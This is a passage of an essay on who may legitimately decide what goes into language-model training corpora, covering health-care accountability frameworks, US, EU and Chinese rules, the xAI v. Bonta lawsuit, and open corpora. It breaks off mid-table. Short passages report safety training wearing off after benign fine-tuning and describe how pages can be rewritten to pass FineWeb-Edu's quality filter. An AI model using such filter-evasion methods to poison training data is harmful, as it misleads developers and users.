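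The main weakness of this approach is that a developer can test only some answers. Suppose a model sets out both sides when asked about lowering the drinking age, but makes the bar owner the villain whenever it is asked for a short story. It would pass a test of direct questions while showing users a slant from its corpus.

A model may also stop giving balanced answers after further training. Maini and colleagues gave several models the same safety training, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. When they then trained the models on harmless mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled in the model with ordinary pretraining, but rose only slightly in those whose pretraining text had included safety material. The experiment covered only harmful requests, so political balance may or may not wear off in the same way.

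Judging neutrality by a model's answers also doesn't make every corpus acceptable. To present a view fairly, a model needs training text by people who hold it and argue for it well. Their opponents' descriptions are a poor substitute. The two sides don't need equal numbers of documents, but a curator would have to check that the filters hadn't removed nearly all of one side's best arguments. A count of left- and right-leaning documents can't show this.

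## Who may decide, and what makes the decision legitimate

Under any standard of neutrality, someone has to make choices that informed people will dispute, such as how to count an article that hundreds of websites have copied. Better evidence won't settle all of these disputes, so some people will still think the decision is wrong. A decision-maker or procedure is legitimate if it gives those people a reason to accept the decision anyway.

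A decision can therefore be legitimate without being right. Stuart Marshall, who closed Wikipedia's discussion about the list of genocides, may have misjudged the balance of scholarship. An editor who thinks so still has some reason to accept the result, because Marshall was not involved in the dispute and gave written reasons that other editors could challenge. Nor does being lawful make a decision legitimate. American law would probably let a developer drop every page about trade unions, and the First Amendment might even protect the choice, but neither fact gives a trade unionist a reason to accept it.

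Trust is also different from legitimacy. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a belief people hold about their rulers, so a survey could in principle measure it. Philosophers usually ask whether people have good reason for that belief. Readers may trust scripted news completely, but their trust doesn't make the scripting any more legitimate. People can also distrust a procedure that treats them fairly.

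Most philosophical work on legitimacy concerns states, which give orders and punish people who disobey. A curator gives the public no orders, so accepting its decision requires less than obedience. People who accept a decision they dislike try to change the corpus by argument, rather than by flooding the web with text or asking a government to impose the opposite slant.

### Ownership and the freedom to leave

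Many private developers may choose their training text without giving outsiders a say, just as a magazine chooses what it prints. They paid for the corpus and computers, and anyone who dislikes the result can use another model. Someone who trains a small model on Catholic theology, and tells its users so, needs no further justification.

The argument works only if people can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished leaving an organisation from complaining to it. People who can't easily leave depend on being able to complain. A chatbot's user can't see which texts shaped an answer, so she may not know she has a reason to leave. Other chatbots may also have learned from similar text. Ceron and colleagues found that different pretraining corpora leaned the same way on all eight policy issues they studied.

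A different product may even run on the same model. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot, an app from SpaceXAI, would use whichever company's model was best for each task. Song (2026), in *Musk's Grok Bot Runs Every Bot on Rival Claude Opus 5.5* (in Korean), reports an employee's statement that all of the app's bots ran on Anthropic's model. If so, a user who had left Claude for Grok Bot because she disliked Anthropic's choice of text would still have been using a model trained on text Anthropic chose.

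Some people affected by a model never chose it, such as a benefits claimant whose caseworker uses it. The case for leaving private firms alone weakens as more people depend on a model they didn't choose, and as competitors reuse the same data. Market share is only part of this, because ten companies that use the same crawl, filters and benchmarks may offer less choice of text than two that use different ones. Although Hugging Face's own models have few users, it may owe people reasons for the FineWeb-Edu grading scale because other developers train on the text that the scale selected.

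### Experts, authors and voters

Experts have a good claim to make some of these decisions. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate for people if following it helps them act on their own reasons better than judging for themselves would. This fits the FineWeb team's choice of a text extractor, since a member of the public who wanted clean text would do well to accept it.

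The argument from expertise fits the team's choice of a quality threshold less well, because someone can be skilled at training models without knowing whether school knowledge matters more than everyday common sense. David Estlund objects more generally in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't entitle a person to rule, since others may reasonably deny that this person knows best. An economist, a tenant and a machine-learning engineer, for example, could each claim the knowledge needed to decide how much weight to give opposing views of housing policy.

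Authors have a different claim, because the corpus consists of their work, but they are only one of the groups involved. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) lists seven, including the people a text describes and the people affected by the finished system. An author's consent also covers only her own text. A novelist can let a developer train on her novel, but she can't authorise the developer to drop somebody else's blog or repeat pages on mathematics.

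Requiring consent can also worsen the balance of a corpus. Accurate news sites are more likely than inaccurate ones to block AI crawlers, so a corpus limited to willing contributors could be less reliable. Authors' consent limits what a curator may take, but it doesn't guide the curator in weighting the remaining text or give the curator any special right to do so.

An elected government can claim to act for everyone within its borders. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, objects that voters don't hold officials to account for specific decisions and almost certainly never will. Few people, for example, would choose a president for his views on training data. Bressman (2003), in *Beyond Accountability*, rejects the theory that a president's control over government agencies makes their decisions legitimate, because it overlooks the danger of arbitrary decisions. An official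 can carry out an elected leader's wishes and still treat similar cases differently for no good reason.

Both articles are about American agencies. Language models raise two further difficulties. Many users live in other countries and can't vote in the election, and governments have an interest in how models describe them. An elected legislature still has a good claim to decide what procedure curators must follow, but a much weaker claim to decide which viewpoints a corpus should favour.

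### Four conditions from health care

Health services regularly have to refuse treatments that some patients need, and reasonable people disagree about which ones to refuse. In a 1997 article about health insurers, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way to make such decisions legitimate, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". As *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, their premise is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on the principles for dividing a budget.

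The framework has four conditions. The middle column below follows the account in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, and the last column adapts each condition to a corpus.

| Condition | In health care | For a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The public can find out what the decision was and why | The curator publishes its main rules and weights, with the reasons for them |
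| Relevant reasons | The decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant | The reasons make sense to people who would have chosen differently |
| Revision and appeal | People can challenge a decision, and new considerations can change it | Outsiders can challenge a rule or weight, and a good challenge changes a later version |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure of the other three | Somebody can check that the curator keeps to the other three |

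In this framework, "fair-minded" people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. They may still disagree about the decision itself.

A corpus curator's task is similar in some ways to an insurer's. Both divide a limited resource, training tokens or money, and in both cases evidence narrows the disagreement without ending it. Daniels and Sabin were writing about insurers, many of them private companies, so they evidently thought that companies, as well as governments, have to justify their decisions.

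Nearly everyone agrees that the purpose of health services is to make people healthier. A corpus has to serve chemistry homework, legal research and jokes, so fewer reasons will count as relevant to everyone. The second condition therefore rules out less for a corpus than for a hospital, though it can still rule out some reasons, such as that a page embarrasses the company's owner. Even within health care, *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* argues for changing the framework to reflect indigenous principles. A corpus for users worldwide would have to satisfy people who disagree even more about what is reasonable.

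Patients also know when an insurer has turned them down, whereas the author of a filtered page usually doesn't know it was filtered. An insurer can explain its decision about one drug, but a curator makes billions of decisions about pages and can't explain each one. It can realistically give reasons for its rules and for how it treats the largest sources. These differences make the conditions harder to satisfy, but no less relevant.

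Experts deciding alone is a problem in both fields. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* studied an Ontario programme for managing waiting times. The experts relied mostly on scientific evidence and similar reasoning, but they had not involved the public. The study concluded that the programme only partly satisfied the second condition, because nobody could know whether the public would have found the same reasons relevant. Most developers of language models also choose training data without involving the public, so they can't know this either.

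A fair procedure can also produce a bad corpus. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health services set priorities and found that 12 used Daniels and Sabin's framework. Eleven of the 16 judged only the procedure, and five looked at consequences. Judging only the procedure would be too narrow for training data, since researchers can measure what a trained model gets wrong. A curator who meets all four of the framework's conditions should still have to change a filter that turns out to damage the model's answers.

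Whoever designs the procedure can also design it to suit themselves. Jernite and colleagues pass on a warning about a "first-mover advantage" in setting standards, where the values that matter to the people who write the standards come before values that others need more urgently. Wikipedia's long-standing editors have a milder form of it. The four conditions don't remove this advantage, but they let outsiders expose it and argue against it.

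### Musk's plan to correct human knowledge

On June 20, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage". He also asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" for the training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* quotes him describing them as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

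It is unclear how far xAI carried out the plan. Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten text, so rewriting training text isn't unusual in itself, and Musk was more open about his aims than many developers are. Anyone can accept "deleting errors" as a relevant reason, but the announcement did not explain how Grok would identify errors or who could overrule it. Looking for facts because they are divisive is harder to justify to an opponent. The offence a claim causes is no evidence of whether it is true, and a collection of true claims chosen because they offend people can still mislead. The replies to Musk's post came from volunteers in his own audience, so they couldn't make up for this.

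Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI launched that October, gives some idea of how the company handles corrections to text Grok has written. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis, journalists' spot checks found slants that matched Musk's politics. Readers can submit corrections through a form for Grok to review. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the reviews had stopped. ThePrint reports that Grok had once dealt with most submissions within minutes but had neither approved nor rejected any since late April.

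PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that several readers had asked Grokipedia to record that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public on June 12. Nobody disputed this, but their requests were still waiting. Two automated accounts had filed 57.8% of all the edit requests in the data, so Grok had been reviewing its own suggestions much of the time. By the end of September the site was updating articles again, according to Monakhova's *Grok Has Started Checking Articles in Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia Again* (in Russian).

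Grokipedia had a procedure for corrections, but xAI could let it lapse for months because nobody had the power to make the company keep it running. The episode shows why Daniels and Sabin included enforcement, though xAI may manage its training corpus differently from its encyclopedia.

### The US order against "woke AI"

A month after Musk's post, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most pervasive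 and destructive ideologies in AI.

The government can claim both democratic authority and a customer's ordinary right to decide what to buy. Trump's executive order on "woke" AI relies on the distinction between buying and regulating. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. But a developer may not want to train one model for the government and another for everyone else, so a large customer's conditions can also affect the model the public uses. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

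Detailed instructions followed in December, when the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model, and for a way to report biased outputs. An agency that wants to know more may ask about steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy, and about changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance doesn't specifically require a list of sources or their weights, so an agency could approve a model as neutral without learning what text it was trained on. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

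Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause in March. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft listed DEI as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that had raised concerns about a revised draft.

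The GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19. It drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the unbiased AI principles, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. Pentagon officials kept the original language. On October 20 they gave buyers templates for enforcing the unbiased AI principles, along with a memo making compliance with the White House directives mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

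Of the four conditions, the GSA best met the one on revision. It published drafts, received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the text. Supporters and opponents of DEI could both accept its new standard of accuracy, but the order gives opponents a special advantage by using DEI as its example of dogma.

The clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. Will reports that the government may suspend a model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the problem. A seller could therefore lose business under a standard it had never seen. The companies that sell models had the chance to comment and the means to do it well, but the people who will read the models' answers had much less influence.

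### Source screening in China

China's government regulates the training text itself. Its Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) require services to uphold "core socialist values" and developers to use data from lawful sources. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires developers to assess each source before collecting text from it, and to reject the whole source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must check the text again after collecting it. Developers who use foreign text must combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion.

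These rules are public, and the 5% threshold is more exact than anything most American developers publish about their sources. Bans on some categories, such as obscenity, would have wide support in many countries, but the rules also prohibit subverting state power and harming the nation's honour. A Chinese dissident has no reason to accept that an accurate report about a massacre should count against a website for harming the nation's honour. The government also can't claim that voters approved the standard in a competitive election.

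The state can enforce its rules, but this doesn't satisfy Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition, which requires enforcing the other three. When critics can't challenge a content rule, strong enforcement makes the rule less legitimate because it removes the other ways the excluded text might reach a model. The same distinction applies to the American clause, although a seller there can refuse the contract and still offer its model to the public.

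### BigScience and shared governance

BigScience came closest to sharing the decisions among many people. The year-long workshop had more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries and trained the language model BLOOM on its ROOTS corpus. Its working group on data governance held that people should have some control over text that they wrote or that describes them.

Jernite and colleagues, who belonged to this group, proposed dividing responsibility among several kinds of organisation. Providers would supply text on stated conditions, hosts around the world would store it, and model developers would use it under licences that passed those conditions on. People could ask a host to remove their text, and developers might have to fetch a fresh copy periodically so that removals took effect. A central body would bring these organisations together with lawyers and advocates for affected groups,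 but would leave local decisions to local organisations.

The group also tried to limit its own authority. It drew its initial values from the workshop's documents, but recognised that the participants represented only a small portion of the world's language users, so it compared the values with human rights treaties and added a rule that they should change in response to the people affected. This is a serious attempt at the second and third conditions, and binding licences would help with the fourth.

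However, Jernite and colleagues explicitly separate governance from the selection and curation of data. Their proposal would help an author get her text removed, but it would give her no say over how much of the corpus is news or which quality filter is used. For those decisions, one has to look at how BigScience built ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon et al., 2022) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that participants had chosen and documented. The rest came from a web crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their languages.

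Local knowledge of this kind gives people a better claim to decide than general expertise in machine learning does, since a fluent speaker can tell when a filter is removing ordinary writing. But it didn't give the participants a mandate from other speakers. They were volunteers, mostly with an interest in research, and nobody had chosen them to represent Vietnamese or Yoruba readers. They also worked under little commercial pressure. A company racing to release its next model would find it harder to wait for 1,000 people to agree.

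### What developers have asked the public

When AI companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how a finished model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. These exercises dealt with questions such as whether a chatbot should give personal opinions, and developers would normally apply the results during post-training.

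It is easier to consult people about a model's behaviour than about its training data, because anyone can read an answer and judge it, but hardly anyone could judge how much of a corpus should be academic papers. However, consulting people only about behaviour leaves out what the model had the chance to learn, and post-training is a poor way to supply knowledge that the corpus lacked.

A panel drawn from the public could answer some questions about a corpus if a developer put the questions in ordinary terms. The panel could discuss whether a model should learn from hateful forum posts in order to recognise abuse, or whether local newspapers deserve extra weight in a language where the government owns the national press. The developer could train small models on each option, as it already does to compare filters, and show the panel how the models' answers differ.

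## What curators disclose and what disclosure would have to show

A panel deciding whether local newspapers deserve extra weight would first need to know how much weight they have now, and why. Few developers of leading models publish the weights or the reasons for them. Disclosures about training data vary greatly in how close they come to meeting Daniels and Sabin's condition that reasons be published. The table ranks these disclosures by what an outsider can do with them.

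| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | See what kinds of text the developer used, such as customers' chats | OpenAI's California filing |
| List of main domains | Look for a large publisher, or compare the list with ratings of reliability | The EU's public summary |
| Search tool | Find out whether a page or phrase is in the corpus | Ai2's OLMoTrace, which matches a model's answers to training text |
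| Filter code and thresholds | Run the filter on any page and measure what it removes | FineWeb-Edu |
| Full corpus | Count things the developer never counted, and train models on altered versions | Dolma, Common Pile |
| Reasons for each decision | Dispute the judgment as well as its effects | FineWeb, in part |
| Log of changes | Check whether an objection changed anything | Version numbers, as in Common Pile v0.1, are a start |

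Suppose a nurse runs a small website on sexual health and suspects that a model never learned from it. A general summary of the training data would show her only that the developer used web pages, since her site is probably too small to appear in a list of main domains. She can use a search tool to confirm that her pages are missing, but she can't tell whether the crawler missed them or a filter dropped them. If the developer publishes its filters, she can run them on her own pages and perhaps discover that a single blocklisted word excluded them. A researcher with the full corpus could estimate how many other health sites disappeared the same way. She needs to know why the developer used the blocklist before she can argue about whether it was worth that loss, and she needs a log of changes to see whether anyone acted on her argument.

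Developers don't have to work through these in order. A company could explain every filter without releasing any of the text, or do the reverse.

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The summary covers every stage of training, but not text that a model retrieves while answering.

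The list of scraped web domains is the most useful part for an outsider. A company must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. (Smaller companies may name the top 5%, or the top 1,000.) A company that had scraped 20 million domains would have to name two million, and anyone could then look for independent newspapers among them or compare the list with Wikipedia's source ratings.

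Companies don't have to disclose their exact mix of sources, though, and they report the amount of text only by choosing one of three very broad ranges. Two companies could file the same list of sources even if one trained on half of a newspaper's articles and the other trained on all of them seven times. The form's section on data processing deals with copyright and the removal of illegal content, so a company can apparently leave out its quality classifier.

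The Commission deliberately left these details out to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential business information. It also requires little detail about licensed text, because the rights holders already know about their own agreements. That makes sense if the aim is to protect copyright, but it tells readers little about which publishers a company chose to pay, which may be among its most important editorial choices. The Commission also hoped that the summary would help other companies judge how diverse a model's data is, but that will be difficult without weights.

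The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they used protected content from a domain that is not on the list. This would let rights holders check individual sites, though more slowly than with a search tool, and compliance is voluntary.

Companies have had to publish summaries of training content for new models since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of the major providers had released updated models. Blankvoort and colleagues also drew up 242 measures for judging whether a summary is clear, complete and usable.

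At that time nobody could penalise a company for publishing nothing. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks after gaining these powers, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the company trained on a particular work.

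### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to the public there since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list of twelve topics it has to cover:

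1. who owns the datasets or where they came from
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, in ranges if necessary
4. what types of data point these are
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
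9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can answer most of the items on California's list in a few words. Items 2 and 9 come closest to requiring reasons, but a developer could answer item 9 by saying it removed low-quality text to improve performance, without explaining what it counted as low quality. The list requires more disclosure than the EU's form about the purpose of filtering but less about sources, since developers don't have to name any domains.

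The law doesn't set its own penalties. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

The companies' filings so far are brief. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, data from partners, text from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. xAI's filing also lists broad categories. Readers can't tell from these categories whether an encyclopedia was given more weight than a forum. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for such statements. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was still among the most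 opaque aspects of AI systems.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California three days before the law took effect and posted its own brief disclosure the next day. In January it asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law takes the company's property. A model's abilities depend on data that its competitors lack, so the sources, size, mixture and cleaning of that data are valuable because they are secret. For example, a developer that trains on the legal website Justia as well as the courts' own sites may gain an advantage, which it would lose if others found out and did the same. The owner of a trade secret has a right to keep others from knowing it, and publication destroys that right. The Fifth Amendment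 forbids the government to take property without compensation, and California offers none.

xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak. On this view, a law that specifies what a company must disclose controls the content of its speech, so the court should apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that laws rarely survive, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. xAI added that datasets are the knowledge base models use to reach conclusions, and that forcing companies to reveal their sources is an indirect attempt to change the viewpoints their models express.

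These arguments are hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the disclosures would be useless to consumers. If a list of sources reveals enough for a competitor to copy a model and for a government to put pressure on the model's viewpoints, it should also reveal something to people who care about those viewpoints. xAI answers that competitors have the expertise to use the information and consumers don't, but journalists and researchers have some of that expertise too, and consumers can read what they publish.

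Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the trade secret argument failed because it was too general. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not say that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so a more specific claim might succeed.

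On speech, he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information about a product they may choose to use. That calls for intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. He reasoned that a consumer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data, and was entitled to avoid a model because its sources seemed politically biased. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

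xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California defended the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of the law, which argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate product information to circulate. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. When the judges heard the case on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold, and developers still have to comply with the law.

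Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, by people who filed a brief against xAI, warns that a win for the company would show others how to challenge every state AI transparency law.

The case also matters for any future law that requires developers to give reasons. Judge Bernal considered a summary of facts about datasets, but an explanation of why a developer preferred one kind of text to another is closer to opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another California law, which made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies, and xAI relies on that ruling. Courts might therefore strike down a duty to explain editorial choices even if they uphold AB 2013. In the United States, published reasons may depend on developers volunteering them or customers asking for them.

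### What open corpora add

The creators of open corpora publish far more than either law requires. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) divides these datasets into three tiers. In every tier, the creators disclose their sources and processing steps in enough detail for someone else to build a similar dataset. Anyone can also download the datasets in the second tier, which include Dolma, the Pile and FineWeb. The third tier adds open licences for the documents themselves, and Common Pile is one of its two examples.

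Biderman's *Building Public Data for LLMs* describes what the third tier involves. For each document in Common Pile, the team recorded the owner, the licence and a link to the original. The team also had people check the licences, because uploaders often attach licences they have no right to grant. On YouTube, for instance, entire episodes of *Sailor Moon* carried an open licence. The checking became much more reliable when the team asked for a reason to disqualify an item instead of asking whether it could use it, although this left less usable data.

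These tiers mainly measure what people may do with a dataset, not whether its creators explained their choices, although Baack and colleagues do recommend giving "reasoning for all steps in the data collection and filtering process". FineWeb comes fairly close to doing this, because its creators published the experiments behind most of their filters.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is the best-known standard for documenting datasets. It lists questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Users learn a great deal from a full set of answers, but a creator can describe the final processing steps without mentioning the alternatives the team rejected.

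### Orr's objection

Orr thinks that more detailed lists of contents would not solve the problem, because knowing what is in a dataset provides little insight into why it is there, "let alone how it can be contested". For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions, but a list of the collected pages would not show that anyone had made a choice.

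He also criticises the documentation that developers do write. They build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers can't see which decisions might have gone the other way, so they don't know what to challenge.

This criticism is largely right about the EU and California summaries. It is less convincing about full corpora, because researchers have found plenty to contest in those without knowing the curators' reasons. Dodge and colleagues showed that C4's word list removed some documents about same-sex marriage, and Waight and colleagues traced scripted news through an open corpus. A developer should respond to findings like these whatever its original reasons were.

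But an outsider who knows only what a corpus contains can misread the developer's choices, for instance by taking Wikipedia's absence from GPT-2's corpus as a judgment of Wikipedia's quality. The right response to a harmful side effect also depends on whether the developer knew about it. If it didn't know, evidence of the harm may be enough to change its mind. If it knew and accepted the harm, critics have to argue that it weighed the harm wrongly, and to do that they need to see its reasoning.

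A company's reasons for filtering text are also inadequate if it doesn't disclose what the dataset contains. It could give an excellent explanation of a filter that it never used, or that removed ten times as much text as it expected. Critics need both the reasons and a way to check the result.

### The costs of openness

Baack and colleagues note that companies used to disclose more, as Google did for its T5 model and Meta for the first LLaMA. They report that the threat of copyright suits is a common explanation for the change. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports, for example, that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok for allegedly pirating books to train it. A company has a poor claim to secrecy if it is hiding piracy. But in the United States it is still unclear when training on copyrighted text is lawful, so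 even a company that believes it has followed the law takes a risk by listing the works it used.

A developer can avoid most of that risk by using only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, but this changes what the model learns. Biderman points out that most public-domain books are very old and often portray women, Muslims and people of colour in problematic ways. She knows of virtually no research on how this affects models. In her team's tests with small models, Common Pile matched or beat older corpora that included copyrighted text, but it did worse than FineWeb-Edu. Making a corpus safe to publish is therefore also an editorial decision, because it can lower the model's quality and skew the viewpoints in its training text.

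Companies that sell models lose some of their advantage over competitors when they disclose how they curate data. Ai2 is a nonprofit, and Hugging Face's business is mainly hosting other people's models and data, so their openness doesn't prove that xAI could be as open without losing business. A company could wait to publish its weights until it had released its next model. Competitors would then gain less, but critics would be arguing about a corpus that the company had already replaced.

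Publishing a filter also helps people write text that gets past it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier passes some rejected pages once they are rewritten in Wikipedia's style, so a propagandist could download it and revise each page until it passed. This can affect only pages written or changed after the filter became public, because nobody can revise the older snapshots in Common Crawl. However, researchers could discover this weakness only because they had access to the classifier. If the filter were secret, someone could still guess that tidy, formal prose does well, but outsiders would find it much harder to show that the filter had a problem.

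Word lists and spam filters are easier to evade when people know the exact entries. A developer could reasonably publish the purpose and error rates of such a filter and show the details only to independent auditors.

These risks come mainly from publishing works, weights and code. Publishing reasons is usually less risky. A developer can explain why it chose an educational scale, and how much text that removed, without naming any copyrighted books or giving propagandists anything to test pages on. Developers neglect this kind of disclosure most, though it is one of the least risky. Auditors would still need access to the corpus to check what the developer says.

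### A curation record

Curators could publish their reasons in the form Wikipedia editors use when they close a discussion in writing. The entry below applies that form to the choice of a cut-off for FineWeb-Edu. The evidence, decision and token counts are Hugging Face's, but the reasons, closer and review terms are invented for an imaginary developer that makes the same choice.

| Field | Entry |
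|---|---|
| Question | What educational score, from 0 to 5, should a web page need to stay in the corpus? |
| Options | No filter, a minimum of 2, a minimum of 3, or a stricter minimum |
| Evidence | Compared with no filter, a minimum of 3 raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. Stricter minimums helped further with knowledge and reasoning but substantially lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense. With a minimum of 3, models became worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Nobody tested whether the pages kept are more accurate than those removed. |
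| Decision | A minimum of 3 |
| Reasons | The model is mainly for schoolwork and science, which justifies some loss of informal language. A stricter minimum would cost too much common sense for a model that also answers everyday questions. The argument that benchmarks settle the matter fails because they point in different directions. The objection that the scale undervalues pages on law and business is sound, and this decision does not resolve it. |
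| Share of tokens affected | Removes 92% of the pool and leaves 1.3 trillion tokens. A minimum of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion. |
| Closed by | A member of staff who did not build the classifier |
| Review | In twelve months, or sooner if someone shows that the classifier rewards style over content |

This entry would be more useful to a tenants' adviser than any of the California filings. She would know that the developer had accepted a loss of pages on law, roughly why it had done so, and that it had not resolved her objection. The rewriting test would be grounds for an early review. The row on evidence also records a test that nobody ran. Developers rarely mention such omissions when they describe a finished dataset.

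The entry has the fault Orr describes, because it reconstructs a past decision as a neat choice between options. Hugging Face's team may have reached its cut-off much less tidily. To avoid this, a developer would have to write each entry when it makes the decision and include the failed attempts. It would then add new entries without deleting old ones, so that the record also logged changes.

The work would be manageable. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu involved roughly a dozen main decisions, from the text extractor to the choice of rating model. A corpus like Dolma 3 would need more entries because it has more sources and weights.

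## How an exclusion or a weighting could be appealed

A tenants' adviser who read such a record could argue that the developer's filter undervalues pages on housing law, but nobody would have to answer her. An appeal is a request that somebody review a curation decision and change it if it is wrong. Developers of leading models generally have no process for appeals about their training text, and the procedures that do exist mostly serve other purposes.

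| Request | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Don't train on my text | A newspaper blocks OpenAI's training crawler |
| Takedown | Remove text that breaks the law or invades my privacy | A novelist reports a pirated copy of her book |
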